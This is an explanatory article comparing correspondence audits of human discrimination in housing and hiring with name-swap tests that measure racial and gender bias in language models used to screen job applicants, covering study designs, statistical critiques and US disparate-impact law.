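# Name-swap tests of language models compared with correspondence audits of human discrimination

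## How matched-applicant tests work, for people and for language models

A matched-applicant test checks for discrimination by comparing how a decision-maker responds to applicants who are alike except for a sign of their group, such as their race or gender. Scholars and community groups in the United States began running such tests on the housing market in the 1950s, using people who posed as applicants. Economists later replaced these testers with written applications. Employers have begun to screen job applicants with language models, the text-producing AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, so researchers now give the models the same kind of written application.

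For *in-person paired testing*, two trained people with matched profiles apply for the same job, home or loan. In a *correspondence audit*, researchers send written applications from fictitious people to real employers, landlords or hosts. In a *name-swap test*, they give a language model the same file under different names. The *cue* is whatever signals group membership, such as a face, an accent, a name or a college. A *matched set* is one file written out under each name being compared, called a *matched pair* if there are two.

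### Paired testers in US housing

The largest in-person tests are four national studies of the American housing market, which the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sponsored between 1977 and 2012. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) reports on the first. About 300 white and 300 Black testers carried out 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. Each tester studied a 37-page manual, had six hours of training and made a practice rental visit and a practice sales visit. Supervisors paired white and Black testers of the same sex who were similar in age, general appearance, income and family size.

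In a rental test, the two testers visited the same office one after the other and asked for the same size of apartment. Each then drove out of the agent's sight and filled in a form of 37 questions without comparing notes. On the simplest question, whether an apartment was available, the white tester fared better in 30 percent of tests and the Black tester in 11 percent. The researchers found no difference in the rest.

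Housing researchers call the 30 percent the gross measure. Subtracting the 11 percent gives the net measure, 19 percentage points. The subtraction matters because two testers can also get different results by luck. Oh and Yinger point out in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (2015) that the white tester may have come first, and someone else may have rented the apartment before her partner arrived. Such luck is common. In the 2012 study, agents treated the white renter better in 28.4 percent of tests and the Black renter better in 19.6 percent, which leaves a net measure of 8.8 points. If anything, the net measure understates discrimination, since it also subtracts cases in which an agent deliberately preferred the minority tester, for instance for a home in a largely minority neighborhood.

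The table draws on Oh and Yinger's comparison of the four studies. Its last two columns give net measures, in percentage points, for rental tests with a Black and a white tester.

| Study | All tests | Metropolitan areas | Only the white tester heard that the advertised home was available | White tester inspected more homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 3,264 | 40 | 19 | 6 |
| 1989 | 3,800 | 25 | 7 | 19 |
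| 2000 | 4,600 | 23 | 4 | 7 |
| 2012 | 8,047 | 28 | 0 | 3 |

In 1977 testers asked for a type of home, and in later rounds they asked for the specific home advertised, so the trend is only approximate. Outright refusal clearly became rarer, though. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) suggests that this may explain the odd jump in the last column, because agents who turned away fewer Black renters had more chances to show them fewer homes than white renters.

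By 2012, testers were recording the steps of a housing search. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) lists what they recorded: whether they got an appointment, whether the agent said anything was available and how many homes, what rent the agent quoted, how many homes the agent showed, and how helpful the agent was. Turner and colleagues found that agents rarely refused minority renters an appointment, but told Black renters of 11.4 percent fewer homes than white renters and showed them 4.2 percent fewer. For Black homebuyers, the gaps were 17.0 and 17.7 percent. In one rental test, an agent showed a white tester two apartments and, two hours later, told a Hispanic tester that nothing was available. That test alone proves little, because the apartments could have been rented in those two hours, so the evidence comes from the imbalance over thousands of visits.

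### Why researchers moved to written applications

One reason was the expense of hiring testers, training them, sending them into the field and debriefing them. The 2012 study cost $9 million, according to the news report *Housing Discrimination* (2013), or about $1,100 for each pair of testers sent out.

The other reason is that researchers cannot randomly assign a race to a person. Two testers of the same age and build still differ in manner, looks and voice, and an employer or agent may respond to any of these differences. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, added that high costs force researchers to rely on a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can determine the whole result. They also worried that testers know what the study is for and may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected answer. Testers in the 1989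 housing study were told its purpose in their training manual, which opened by thanking them for helping in a "study of housing discrimination".

Specialists disagree about how much this matters. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman thought that unmatched traits could seriously bias the results, in an unknown direction, while Yinger thought serious bias unlikely. In the 2000 housing study, researchers recorded some of the testers' real characteristics, such as income and education, and found that controlling for them barely changed the estimates. This suggests that the recorded characteristics caused little bias, but it doesn't rule out bias from traits the researchers didn't record.

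A written application removes the problem because a researcher can assign names to résumés at random. But the researcher learns much less. A tester who spends an hour with an agent can record which homes the agent offered and on what terms, while a letter or e-mail yields only the first response.

### Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés

Most later work is modeled on Bertrand and Mullainathan's correspondence audit. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered help-wanted advertisements in the Sunday editions of *The Boston Globe* and *The Chicago Tribune* for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and adapted each for the other city by substituting local schools and employers. They then sorted the résumés into higher-quality and lower-quality groups.

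The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to pick names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, 30 people per name, and dropped names that most people did not associate with the intended race. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, although both were distinctively African American in the birth records. A *manipulation check* is a separate measurement, like this one, of whether people read a cue as the researcher intends.

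For each advertisement, the researchers usually chose four suitable résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. Within each quality group, they randomly gave one résumé an African American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own telephone number with a voice mailbox. The researchers counted an invitation to interview, by phone or e-mail, as a callback.

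They sent 4,870 résumés in answer to more than 1,300 advertisements, half under each kind of name. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with African American names. The difference can be stated as a ratio or as a gap, and confusing the two causes trouble throughout this literature. The ratio of the two rates is 1.50, so white names drew 50 percent more callbacks. The *callback gap*, the difference between the rates, is 3.20 percentage points, or about three extra callbacks for every hundred résumés. The ratio is large because callbacks were rare. If employers had called back half the applicants with African American names, the same gap would have meant a ratio of only 1.06. At the 2004 rates, an applicant with a white name needed to send about ten résumés per callback, and one with an African American name about fifteen.

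When the same data are counted by advertisement, the employer called nobody in 83 percent of cases. Employers favored the white applicants in 8.4 percent of cases and the African American applicants in 3.5 percent, so unequal treatment again went in both directions but favored white applicants more often. A better résumé also helped white applicants more, raising their callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent, while the rate for African American applicants rose from 6.2 to 6.7 percent.

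Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so the names caused the gap in callbacks. It is less clear what employers inferred from them. Some may not have noticed the name, and others may have inferred social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan also acknowledged that callbacks are a crude outcome because they don't measure job offers or wages, and that many people find work through acquaintances rather than advertisements.

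### The same design in short-term rentals

Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2015), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, applied the method to Airbnb, a website where people rent out rooms and homes for short stays. According to the Harvard Gazette (2015), they created 20 guest profiles, ten men and ten women, identical except for their names. Half of each group had distinctively white names and half had distinctively African American ones. In July 2015, the researchers used these profiles to ask the hosts of about 6,400 listings in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington, D.C., whether the place was free on a particular weekend.

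Hosts accepted roughly 50 percent of requests from guests with white names and 42 percent of those from guests with African American names, according to *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Sharing Cities Alliance's digest of the paper. The 8-point gap is more than twice the one in the résumé experiment, but the relative difference is much smaller, with guests with African American names accepted 16 percent less often. Edelman and colleagues found the difference among both Black and white hosts, and among both men and women.

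Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins, in *Racial Discrimination and Housing Outcomes in the United States Rental Market*, tested whether discrimination in first replies predicts who ends up with the home. They logged more than 25,000 interactions with rental managers in the 50 largest US cities, matched the properties to records of actual rentals, and found that it does. This is good evidence that the first reply audits measure is a useful stand-in for the final outcome, at least for renting.

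### The same file, put to a language model

A name-swap test uses the same design, with a language model in place of the employer. The *prompt* is all the text sent to the model, including both instructions and materials. A *prompt template* is the fixed instruction text, with slots where the researcher inserts each file and name. *Sampling temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each next word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. *Post-training* is the later phase of training, in which developers adjust a model that has already learned from an enormous body of text toward the outputs they want.

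Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a test that closely follows the résumé experiments, especially a later and larger one by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. They started from about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made up four candidate profiles for each, with schools, degrees, grades, past employers and job titles. They then made two copies of every profile, identical except for the name, and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

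Gao and colleagues sent each copy to the model in a separate prompt, with the temperature set to zero. They told the model to act as a hiring manager screening an application, gave it the firm, job title, location and date of the posting along with the profile, and instructed it to answer with one word, "yes" for a phone screen or "no" for a rejection. A program recorded the first "yes" or "no" in each reply, and they discarded replies that contained neither. Repeating this for all the files gave 24,024 matched pairs, or 48,048 answers, for each of 14 models. The prompt did not describe the job's duties, so the models had less information than most recruiters do.

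The arithmetic is simple. A pair in which both copies get the same answer adds nothing to the gap. All the information sits in the *discordant pairs*, those in which one copy gets a yes and the other a no. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named copy in 953 pairs and only the Black-named copy in 443. The callback gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

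in favor of white names. The other 94 percent of pairs got matching answers. This model said yes to 91 percent of all candidates, so the ratio between the two groups was only about 1.02.

The 13 newer models, all from 2024 or later, showed either no clear gap or one in favor of Black names. The largest such gap was 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Gao and colleagues think post-training probably caused the change of direction. It may have, but their data cannot separate its effect from those of other changes between releases, because they compared finished models rather than stages of training and only one of their 14 models dates from 2023.

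Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used the real résumés and interview transcripts of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They first computed an *adverse impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, from the original files. US regulators treat a ratio of 80 percent or lower as a warning sign. But a low ratio may reflect real differences between the applicants. To rule that out, the researchers rewrote every file in eight versions, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, changing names, titles and pronouns to match. The models rated each version from 1 to 5. As a manipulation check, the researchers also asked the models to state the applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90 percent of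 the answers matched the intended group. Most of the eight models scored women somewhat above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat above white ones.

Another 2024 study, *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, found the opposite result on race. It had models write more than 2 million e-mails conveying hiring decisions, and the models tended to favor white applicants. The two studies used different tasks and materials, so neither result refutes the other, but together they make it hard to speak of a single bias of language models in hiring. Researchers have also used the method in lending and medicine, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one project that used 14.8 million prompts.

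### The two methods side by side

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore sent each employer four different résumés and assigned the names at random, so that differences between the résumés would even out over many advertisements. Some e-mail audits send each landlord only one message, which, as Oh and Yinger explain, lowers the risk of detection but requires a larger sample. A language model doesn't remember earlier prompts when each is sent separately, so a researcher can show it the identical file under both names. The researcher can also resubmit the file under the same name to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The *noise floor* is the difference to expect when the group signal has no effect, and any gap has to be clearly larger than that to suggest an effect.

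The field method has its own advantage in that it tests real decisions. A Boston employer who ignored a résumé sent under the name Lakisha Washington was filling an actual vacancy. No one was hiring through the prompts in the language-model studies, and *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* concedes that employers would probably not use a model in quite the way it tested.

| | Correspondence audit | Name-swap test |
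|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An employer, landlord or host who takes the applicant for real | A language model, following instructions that the researcher usually wrote |
| What the researcher varies | The name, assigned at random across comparable applications | The name, sometimes with titles and pronouns, on an identical file |
| What the researcher records | A callback, a reply or an acceptance | A yes or no, a rating, or a longer text |
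| Cost | Moderate: months of fieldwork for Bertrand and Mullainathan's 4,870 résumés, though far cheaper than live testers | Low per answer: Gao and colleagues collected 48,048 from each model on race alone |
| Can the same decision-maker judge the same file twice? | Hardly ever, because duplicates arouse suspicion | Yes, as often as the researcher likes |

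## Deciding what the test is meant to show

Some tests of language models in hiring have found favoritism toward women and minorities, and others have found penalties against minority applicants. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) lists results of both kinds and points out that the studies differ in their models, files, cues and measures, so nobody can tell which differences produced the conflicting results. In one of the listed studies, the models favored some groups when comparing candidates for a job but penalized the same groups when proposing a salary for one candidate at a time. A researcher therefore has to settle which effect the test should measure, and on which decision, before choosing names or writing a prompt.

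### The effect of a name on one decision

Take a set of N files. Let Yᵢ(W) stand for the decision on file i under a distinctively white name and Yᵢ(B) for the decision on the same file under a distinctively Black name, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Statisticians call these two *potential outcomes*, because either could happen, whether or not anyone gets to see it. The effect of the name on that file is Yᵢ(W) − Yᵢ(B), which can only be 1, 0 or −1. The average effect is

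τ = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(W) − Yᵢ(B)]

Both a correspondence audit and a name-swap test try to estimate this average. Statisticians call such a target quantity the *estimand*.

An employer usually reveals only one of the two outcomes. Bertrand and Mullainathan could see how a Boston firm responded to a résumé from Emily Walsh, but not how it would have responded to the same résumé from Lakisha Washington. If names are assigned at random, the responses to white-named résumés show roughly how employers would, on average, have treated the other résumés under white names. The researchers also had to assume that one applicant's name did not affect the response to another applicant. That is doubtful when four résumés arrive for one vacancy, since a firm with time for only one interview may pass over Lakisha because it has already called Emily.

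A researcher can have a model judge both versions of the file in separate sessions. The researcher therefore sees both potential outcomes and needs neither assumption. If the model's answers vary by chance, the researcher replaces Y with the probability of a yes, estimated by asking repeatedly.

Seeing both outcomes also shows how often the name favors each applicant, while an audit's average shows only the difference. A callback gap of 3.2 points could mean that 3.2 percent of employers would call only Emily and none would call only Lakisha, or that 10 percent would call only Emily and 6.8 percent only Lakisha. Gao and colleagues could count both kinds of case for GPT-3.5-turbo. The name changed the answer in the white applicant's favor in 4.0 percent of pairs and in the Black applicant's favor in 1.8 percent. If those two figures had been equal, the average gap would have been zero even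 though the name still changed some answers.

Other assumptions of correspondence audits also apply to tests of models. The average depends on the files, jobs, names and instructions that the researcher chose, so it describes an employer's screening tool only if those resemble what the employer uses. The model's answer also has to correspond to something the employer would act on. If a name suggests age, class or religion as well as race, τ is still the effect of the name but not of race alone. Because a company that hosts a model may update it, both versions of a file should go to the same release.

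### The Heckman-Siegelman critique

In 1993 James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more awkward objection than the one they made about unmatched testers. It applies even if written applications are perfectly matched and employers believe that the two groups are equally good on average. According to Neumark, researchers ignored it for nearly two decades. His paper *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) sets out the problem and proposes a correction.

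The critique starts from a simple picture of hiring. An employer judges a candidate on the quality visible in the file plus an unobserved part, which covers everything relevant that the file leaves out. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the candidate gets an interview. Let q be the visible quality, measured from the threshold, so that q = −1 describes a file one unit too weak. Let the unobserved part follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation, or spread, of σ. The chance of acceptance is then

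P(yes) = Φ(q / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An employer who discriminates subtracts a penalty from q for one group. In the table nobody does so, and the groups differ only in spread.

| Visible quality of the file | Accepted, group with spread 1 | Accepted, group with spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the threshold | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% |
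| One unit above the threshold | 84.1% | 74.8% |

A candidate with a weak file gets through only if the unobserved part is unusually good, and one with a strong file fails only if it is unusually bad. Both extremes are more common in the group with the wider spread. So a researcher who sends out weak résumés would report a gap of about nine points against the group with the narrower spread, and one who sends out strong résumés would report the same gap against the other group, even though neither employer penalized anyone.

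Under the formula, a spread only about 14 percent narrower for Black applicants would account for all of Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback gap without any penalty.

Neumark's correction relies on files of differing quality. When the unobserved part varies more for one group, a better file improves that group's chances by less, and the size of the shortfall gives the ratio of the spreads. In the table, one group's chances rise from 15.9 to 84.1 percent, which on the bell curve is a rise from −1 to +1 standard deviations, or 2. The other group's chances rise from 25.2 to 74.8 percent, which is a rise from −0.67 to +0.67, or 1.33. Dividing 2 by 1.33 gives the ratio of the spreads, 1.5. Multiplying the second group's values by 1.5 turns them into −1 and +1, the same as the first group's, so there is no difference left to attribute to a penalty. If employers had applied a penalty, the two sets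 of values would still differ after this step, and the difference would estimate it. With real data, Neumark estimates the penalty and the spreads together using a *heteroskedastic probit*, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the spread differ between groups.

The correction assumes a particular distribution for the unobserved part, and it assumes that employers value a given improvement in the file equally for both groups. If some employers discriminate only against highly educated Black applicants, a degree would help Black applicants less, and the correction would count this discrimination as a difference in spread. A study that varies several qualifications can partly check for this. If only the spreads differ, the effect of every qualification should shrink by the same proportion, so if the effect of a degree shrinks far more than that of work experience, the spreads are not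 the only difference.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment is one of the few with the necessary data, because they used résumés of higher and lower quality. As the previous section noted, a better résumé helped Black applicants less than white ones. In Neumark's model, this weaker response implies a wider spread for Black applicants, whereas a narrower one would be needed to explain the gap away. Because callbacks were rare, a wider spread would have helped Black applicants, so the raw gap would understate the penalty. The evidence is thin, however, because the small rise in callbacks that Black applicants got from a better résumé was not statistically significant.

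Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), applied the correction to all ten studies they could find with suitable data, from Sweden, Spain, Malaysia, Canada and elsewhere. The findings of the four housing studies held up. In the six labor-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. An estimate can lose significance without being wrong, because the correction has to estimate an additional quantity from the same data, which makes its results less precise. Still, after the correction, the labor-market studies no longer agreed on the direction of the effect, as they originally had.

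It is debatable whether a gap that comes only from differing spreads should be called discrimination. Neumark thinks it shouldn't, and regards it as mostly an artifact of the quality level the researcher chose. Yet he also notes that US rules forbid employers to assume that races or sexes differ in traits the application doesn't show, and it is hard to see why this would cover assumptions about averages but not about spread. Either way, the name changed the decisions on those files, so τ is correct for them. But τ is not a general penalty, and stronger or weaker files may show a different gap.

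### Yes-or-no answers and scores from a model

Neumark's discussion of employers gives a reason to doubt that the same thing could happen in a language model. An employer who sees only the résumé should make the same decision every time the résumés are identical, so Neumark has to add some randomness, such as differences between firms, to get acceptance rates at all. A model at temperature zero is much like that employer, since it should return one fixed answer for each prompt.

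In a name-swap test, though, the variation can come from the files and job advertisements. A model set to temperature zero applies a threshold, since it outputs yes when it gives that word a higher probability than no. Two names could produce the same average leaning toward yes, while under one of them the leaning rises further for good résumés and falls further for poor ones. The yes rates would then follow the pattern in the table, with a gap that reverses as the files improve, even if the model had no beliefs about hidden productivity.

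GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91 percent of the candidates in Gao and colleagues' test, so most of the files were well above its threshold for a yes. A gap between groups in that test is weak evidence about the gap for a job where the same model would reject nine candidates in ten. A single yes rate for each group also can't show whether the name lowers the model's assessment or only changes how much the assessment varies.

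This problem is easier to fix in a model test than in a field audit. Researchers can write weak, middling and strong versions of each file, submit all of them under every name and see whether the gap changes with quality. They don't need to infer the spreads from a statistical model, or guess how the test files compare with real applicants before they can tell the direction of the bias.

Asking for a score also helps. In the example above, the two groups have the same average assessment at each level of quality, so comparing average scores would correctly show no penalty. Neumark makes the same point about field experiments that record a price, such as a car repair quote, where discrimination is easier to identify.

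Using a score from 1 to 5 only partly avoids the threshold problem. A candidate at 5 can't go higher, so the scale can hide a difference among the strongest files, and an employer who interviews everyone rated 4 or above reintroduces a threshold. If the employer will use a cutoff, the researcher should report both the gap in pass rates at that cutoff and the gap in average scores, because pass rates describe what happens to applicants, while average scores are better at revealing a general penalty.

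### Differential treatment and adverse impact

The tests described so far measure whether a name changes the decision on a given file, which is *differential treatment*. Regulators often ask whether a tool selects one group less often than another when real people apply, which is *adverse impact*. Gaebler and colleagues measured both on the same Texas teaching applications, in the study introduced in the previous section.

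They obtained 1,373 applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. Of these applicants, 67 percent were women, and 45 percent were Black, 39 percent white and 10 percent Hispanic. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate candidates, so they built a plausible screening tool themselves. In this tool, the model received the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. It then wrote a summary, rated the candidate's experience, professionalism and fit, and gave an overall recommendation from 1, "definitely do not hire", to 5, "definitely hire".

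To test for adverse impact, they ran the original applications through GPT-3.5 and counted everyone who scored at or above a cutoff as selected. The result depended on the cutoff. When only a 5 counted, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and women more often than men. With a cutoff of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and men and women about equally. With a cutoff of 3, it selected all the groups at nearly the same rate.

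Gaebler and colleagues warn that these ratios are imprecise. The pool contained about 80 Hispanic and 312 white applicants, and 23 percent of all applicants received a 5. By a rough calculation, if the model selected both groups at that rate, chance alone could easily produce an adverse impact ratio between about 0.64 and 1.57. The regulators' 80 percent test could therefore fail a fair tool or pass an unfair one on this pool.

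The researchers also rewrote each application in eight versions, because even a precise ratio would not have shown the cause. This gave 6,408 files for each of eight models. Each real application served as its own comparison, which removed differences in ability between applicants and most of the noise.

The effects of the names and pronouns were much clearer than the impact ratios, and they mostly favored women and minority applicants. The largest differences were around a fifth of a standard deviation of the ratings. Mistral's models showed smaller racial differences than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt. It also held when they moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, which makes it less likely that the models were responding to the diversity of the Texas district.

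Neither measurement can replace the other. A name effect in favor of a group can offset something else in the files that counts against it, leaving selection rates equal. A tool that receives no names will show no name effect but may still select one group less often because of other details. When the researchers removed names and pronouns from the original applications, the impact ratios barely changed. They therefore call a correspondence experiment a conservative measure of disparate impact. Finding no name effect shows only that the model did not respond to the cue the researcher varied.

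These results are for models from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind what employers can buy today. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), keeps the main finding and describes the models as "slightly favoring women and non-White candidates". It adds a hypothesis that the disparities come from post-training meant to correct bias, but says the cause is unclear. *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, an article in the university magazine Knowledge at Wharton, counts 11 models, three more than the 2024 version tested. Testing more models of the same generation makes the finding less likely to be peculiar to one product, but it cannot show what current models do.

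### Whether race can be switched on its own

The notation Yᵢ(W) − Yᵢ(B) suggests that a researcher can change a person's race and leave everything else about them the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues against this idea in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). On Kohler-Hausmann's account, race is a social category, and being Black in the United States partly consists of how institutions treat a person, where their family could live, which schools were open to them and what other people take all of this to mean. No Black applicant is therefore identical to a white applicant in every other respect, because many of those respects are part of the category. Holding them fixed removes much of the thing whose effect the researcher wants to measure.

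The objection matters in practice because anyone who builds a matched set must decide which details belong to race and which belong to the rest of the file. Gaebler and colleagues had to decide how to treat colleges, since some applicants might have attended a historically Black university, which is both a qualification and a sign of race. They replaced every applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random, and deleted mentions of a husband or wife, of being a parent and of ethnic background. These were sensible choices for isolating the effect of names and pronouns. But a model that marks down graduates of historically Black universities would pass this test, and no experimental design can determine whether marking them down is racial discrimination, because the answer depends on what race is.

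The usual reply is to make a narrower claim. A researcher cannot assign race but can assign a signal of race, and does so at a definite moment, when the decision-maker reads the name. James Greiner and Donald Rubin developed this approach in 2011, treating the perception of a trait, rather than the trait itself, as the thing that varies. Neumark makes a similar distinction in a footnote, observing that Bertrand and Mullainathan strictly compared applicants who had Black-sounding names with applicants who did not. On this reading, τ is the average effect of a perceived signal, and the counterfactual only requires an employer to read a different name at the top of Emily Walsh's page, with her life unchanged.

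The reply works. It makes τ well defined and covers an important kind of wrong, since few people would defend an employer who calls Emily and ignores Lakisha on the same résumé. But it gives up any claim to measure the whole effect of race on someone's chances of a job. It also leaves a moral judgment to be made outside the experiment, because the size of an effect doesn't explain why responding to that signal is unfair. The narrower reading fits a language model especially well, since the model has only the text and never meets an applicant. The wider question applies again once real applicants submit files, because their lives have shaped what those files contain.

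### What the law asks for

The legal measures mostly concern adverse impact. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers employers that use machine learning or similar software to classify or recommend people for jobs. As Gaebler and colleagues described it in 2024, an independent auditor must calculate an adverse impact ratio for each race and gender category, and the results must be public. Employers don't have to act on a disparity, and they decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Only 19 audits appeared in the first six months. The law doesn't require employers to measure how a name affects a decision, so they could comply fully without running a name-swap test.

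The 80 percent warning line comes from the federal *four-fifths rule*. If a tool advances 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the line. The rule concerns real applicant pools, but the same ratio can be calculated for matched tests. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give 0.67, well below the line. GPT-3.5-turbo's yes rates in Gao and colleagues' test give about 0.98, well above it, even though the gap of 2.12 percentage points is two-thirds the size of Bertrand and Mullainathan's. When a tool accepts nearly everyone, names can change hundreds of decisions while the ratio stays far above 0.80.

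The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and whose legal basis is now disputed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has also read it to cover *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group. In a disparate impact case, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

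On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which declares the Guidelines unconstitutional. The office mainly argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. In its view, disparate impact should count only where it gives strong reason to infer intentional discrimination, and almost any rational business purpose should satisfy the second step.

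The opinion does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers that the opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still face disparate-impact claims. Agencies have nonetheless begun to act on it. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has listed repeal of the Guidelines among its plans, and the law firm Ogletree describes that listing as a statement of intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidance on unintentional discrimination.

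If the Justice Department's reading prevails, evidence of differential treatment will probably matter more, because a ratio alone would no longer be enough. A name-swap test supplies such evidence by showing that the same file got a different answer under a different name. According to Neumark, organizations that audit human employers can already bring claims in US courts based on what they find. The test can't settle whether a judge would treat a model's response to a name as the employer's own intent.

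The court in *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case about hiring software, has not yet addressed such questions. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

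On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse the nationwide classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday argues that employers made the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says the data exchanged in the case contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age. Nobody can compute an impact ratio without knowing who belongs to which group. Gaebler and colleagues had the same problem with race and gender, and had to code both by watching the interview videos.

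Workday bases one of its arguments on a comparison of outcomes. It says applicants describe the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is hard to interpret because nobody assigned the features at random, so the two sets of employers may have had different jobs and applicants. Declarations from people who joined a lawsuit are also a poor sample of everyone who applied. The court has made no finding on whether the software discriminated and will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

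## Choosing names and checking what else they signal

The name effect τ measures the effect of race only if the names signal different races and differ in nothing else that might affect the decision. Such names are hard to find. An employer who sees the name Lakisha Washington on a résumé may assume she is a Black woman, and may also guess her age and whether her parents went to college. Guadalupe Hernandez may suggest someone born abroad. Some names are also less familiar than others. If the decision changes with the name, the gap reflects the combined effect of all these differences and doesn't show which ones mattered.

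### When a gap can be read as an effect of race alone

Political scientists have the same difficulty with survey experiments, in which they describe an imaginary situation, vary one detail and compare people's answers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, discuss an experiment that asks people whether they would support attacking a country that is developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country is "a democracy" and others that it is "not a democracy". Those who read "a democracy" are also more likely to picture a country in Europe. If they oppose the attack, researchers can't tell whether it is because they think the country is democratic or because they think it is European.

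The condition that rules this out is *information equivalence*. Let Z be the name on the file, with 1 for a distinctively Black name and 0 for a distinctively white one. Let B stand for a reader's other beliefs about the applicant, such as age, birthplace and family background. Information equivalence holds if

Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every reader i

so that changing the name leaves all the other beliefs where they were. The name can then affect the decision only through the race that the reader perceives. If the names are also assigned at random, the gap has the same sign as the effect of perceived race, and its size follows from a division:

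effect of perceived race = gap in decisions / change in the share of readers who perceive a Black applicant

Suppose a Black name lowers callbacks by 3 percentage points, but only 75 percent of employers notice what it signals. The effect on those who notice is 3 / 0.75, or 4 points. Dafoe and colleagues show that if information equivalence fails, the gap has no necessary relationship to the effect of race. It could be too large, too small, or have the wrong sign.

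Dafoe and colleagues expect that a name will often change readers' beliefs about background traits it is not supposed to affect. They reason that people who learn one fact about a case adjust their beliefs about everything that tends to go with it in the real world. For example, Black Americans have lower incomes on average than white Americans, so a reader who knows this and sees a Black name should expect a lower income. Assigning names at random doesn't prevent this, because it balances the files but not what readers infer from the names. Researchers can still detect the problem by asking readers about those background traits, which Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test.

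They also tried three remedies on survey respondents. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work. Stating background details in the text controlled respondents' beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. The most broadly effective remedy was a story in which the trait of interest came about by chance and so carried no information about anything else. A résumé probably could not include such a story about the applicant's race.

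### What people infer from the names

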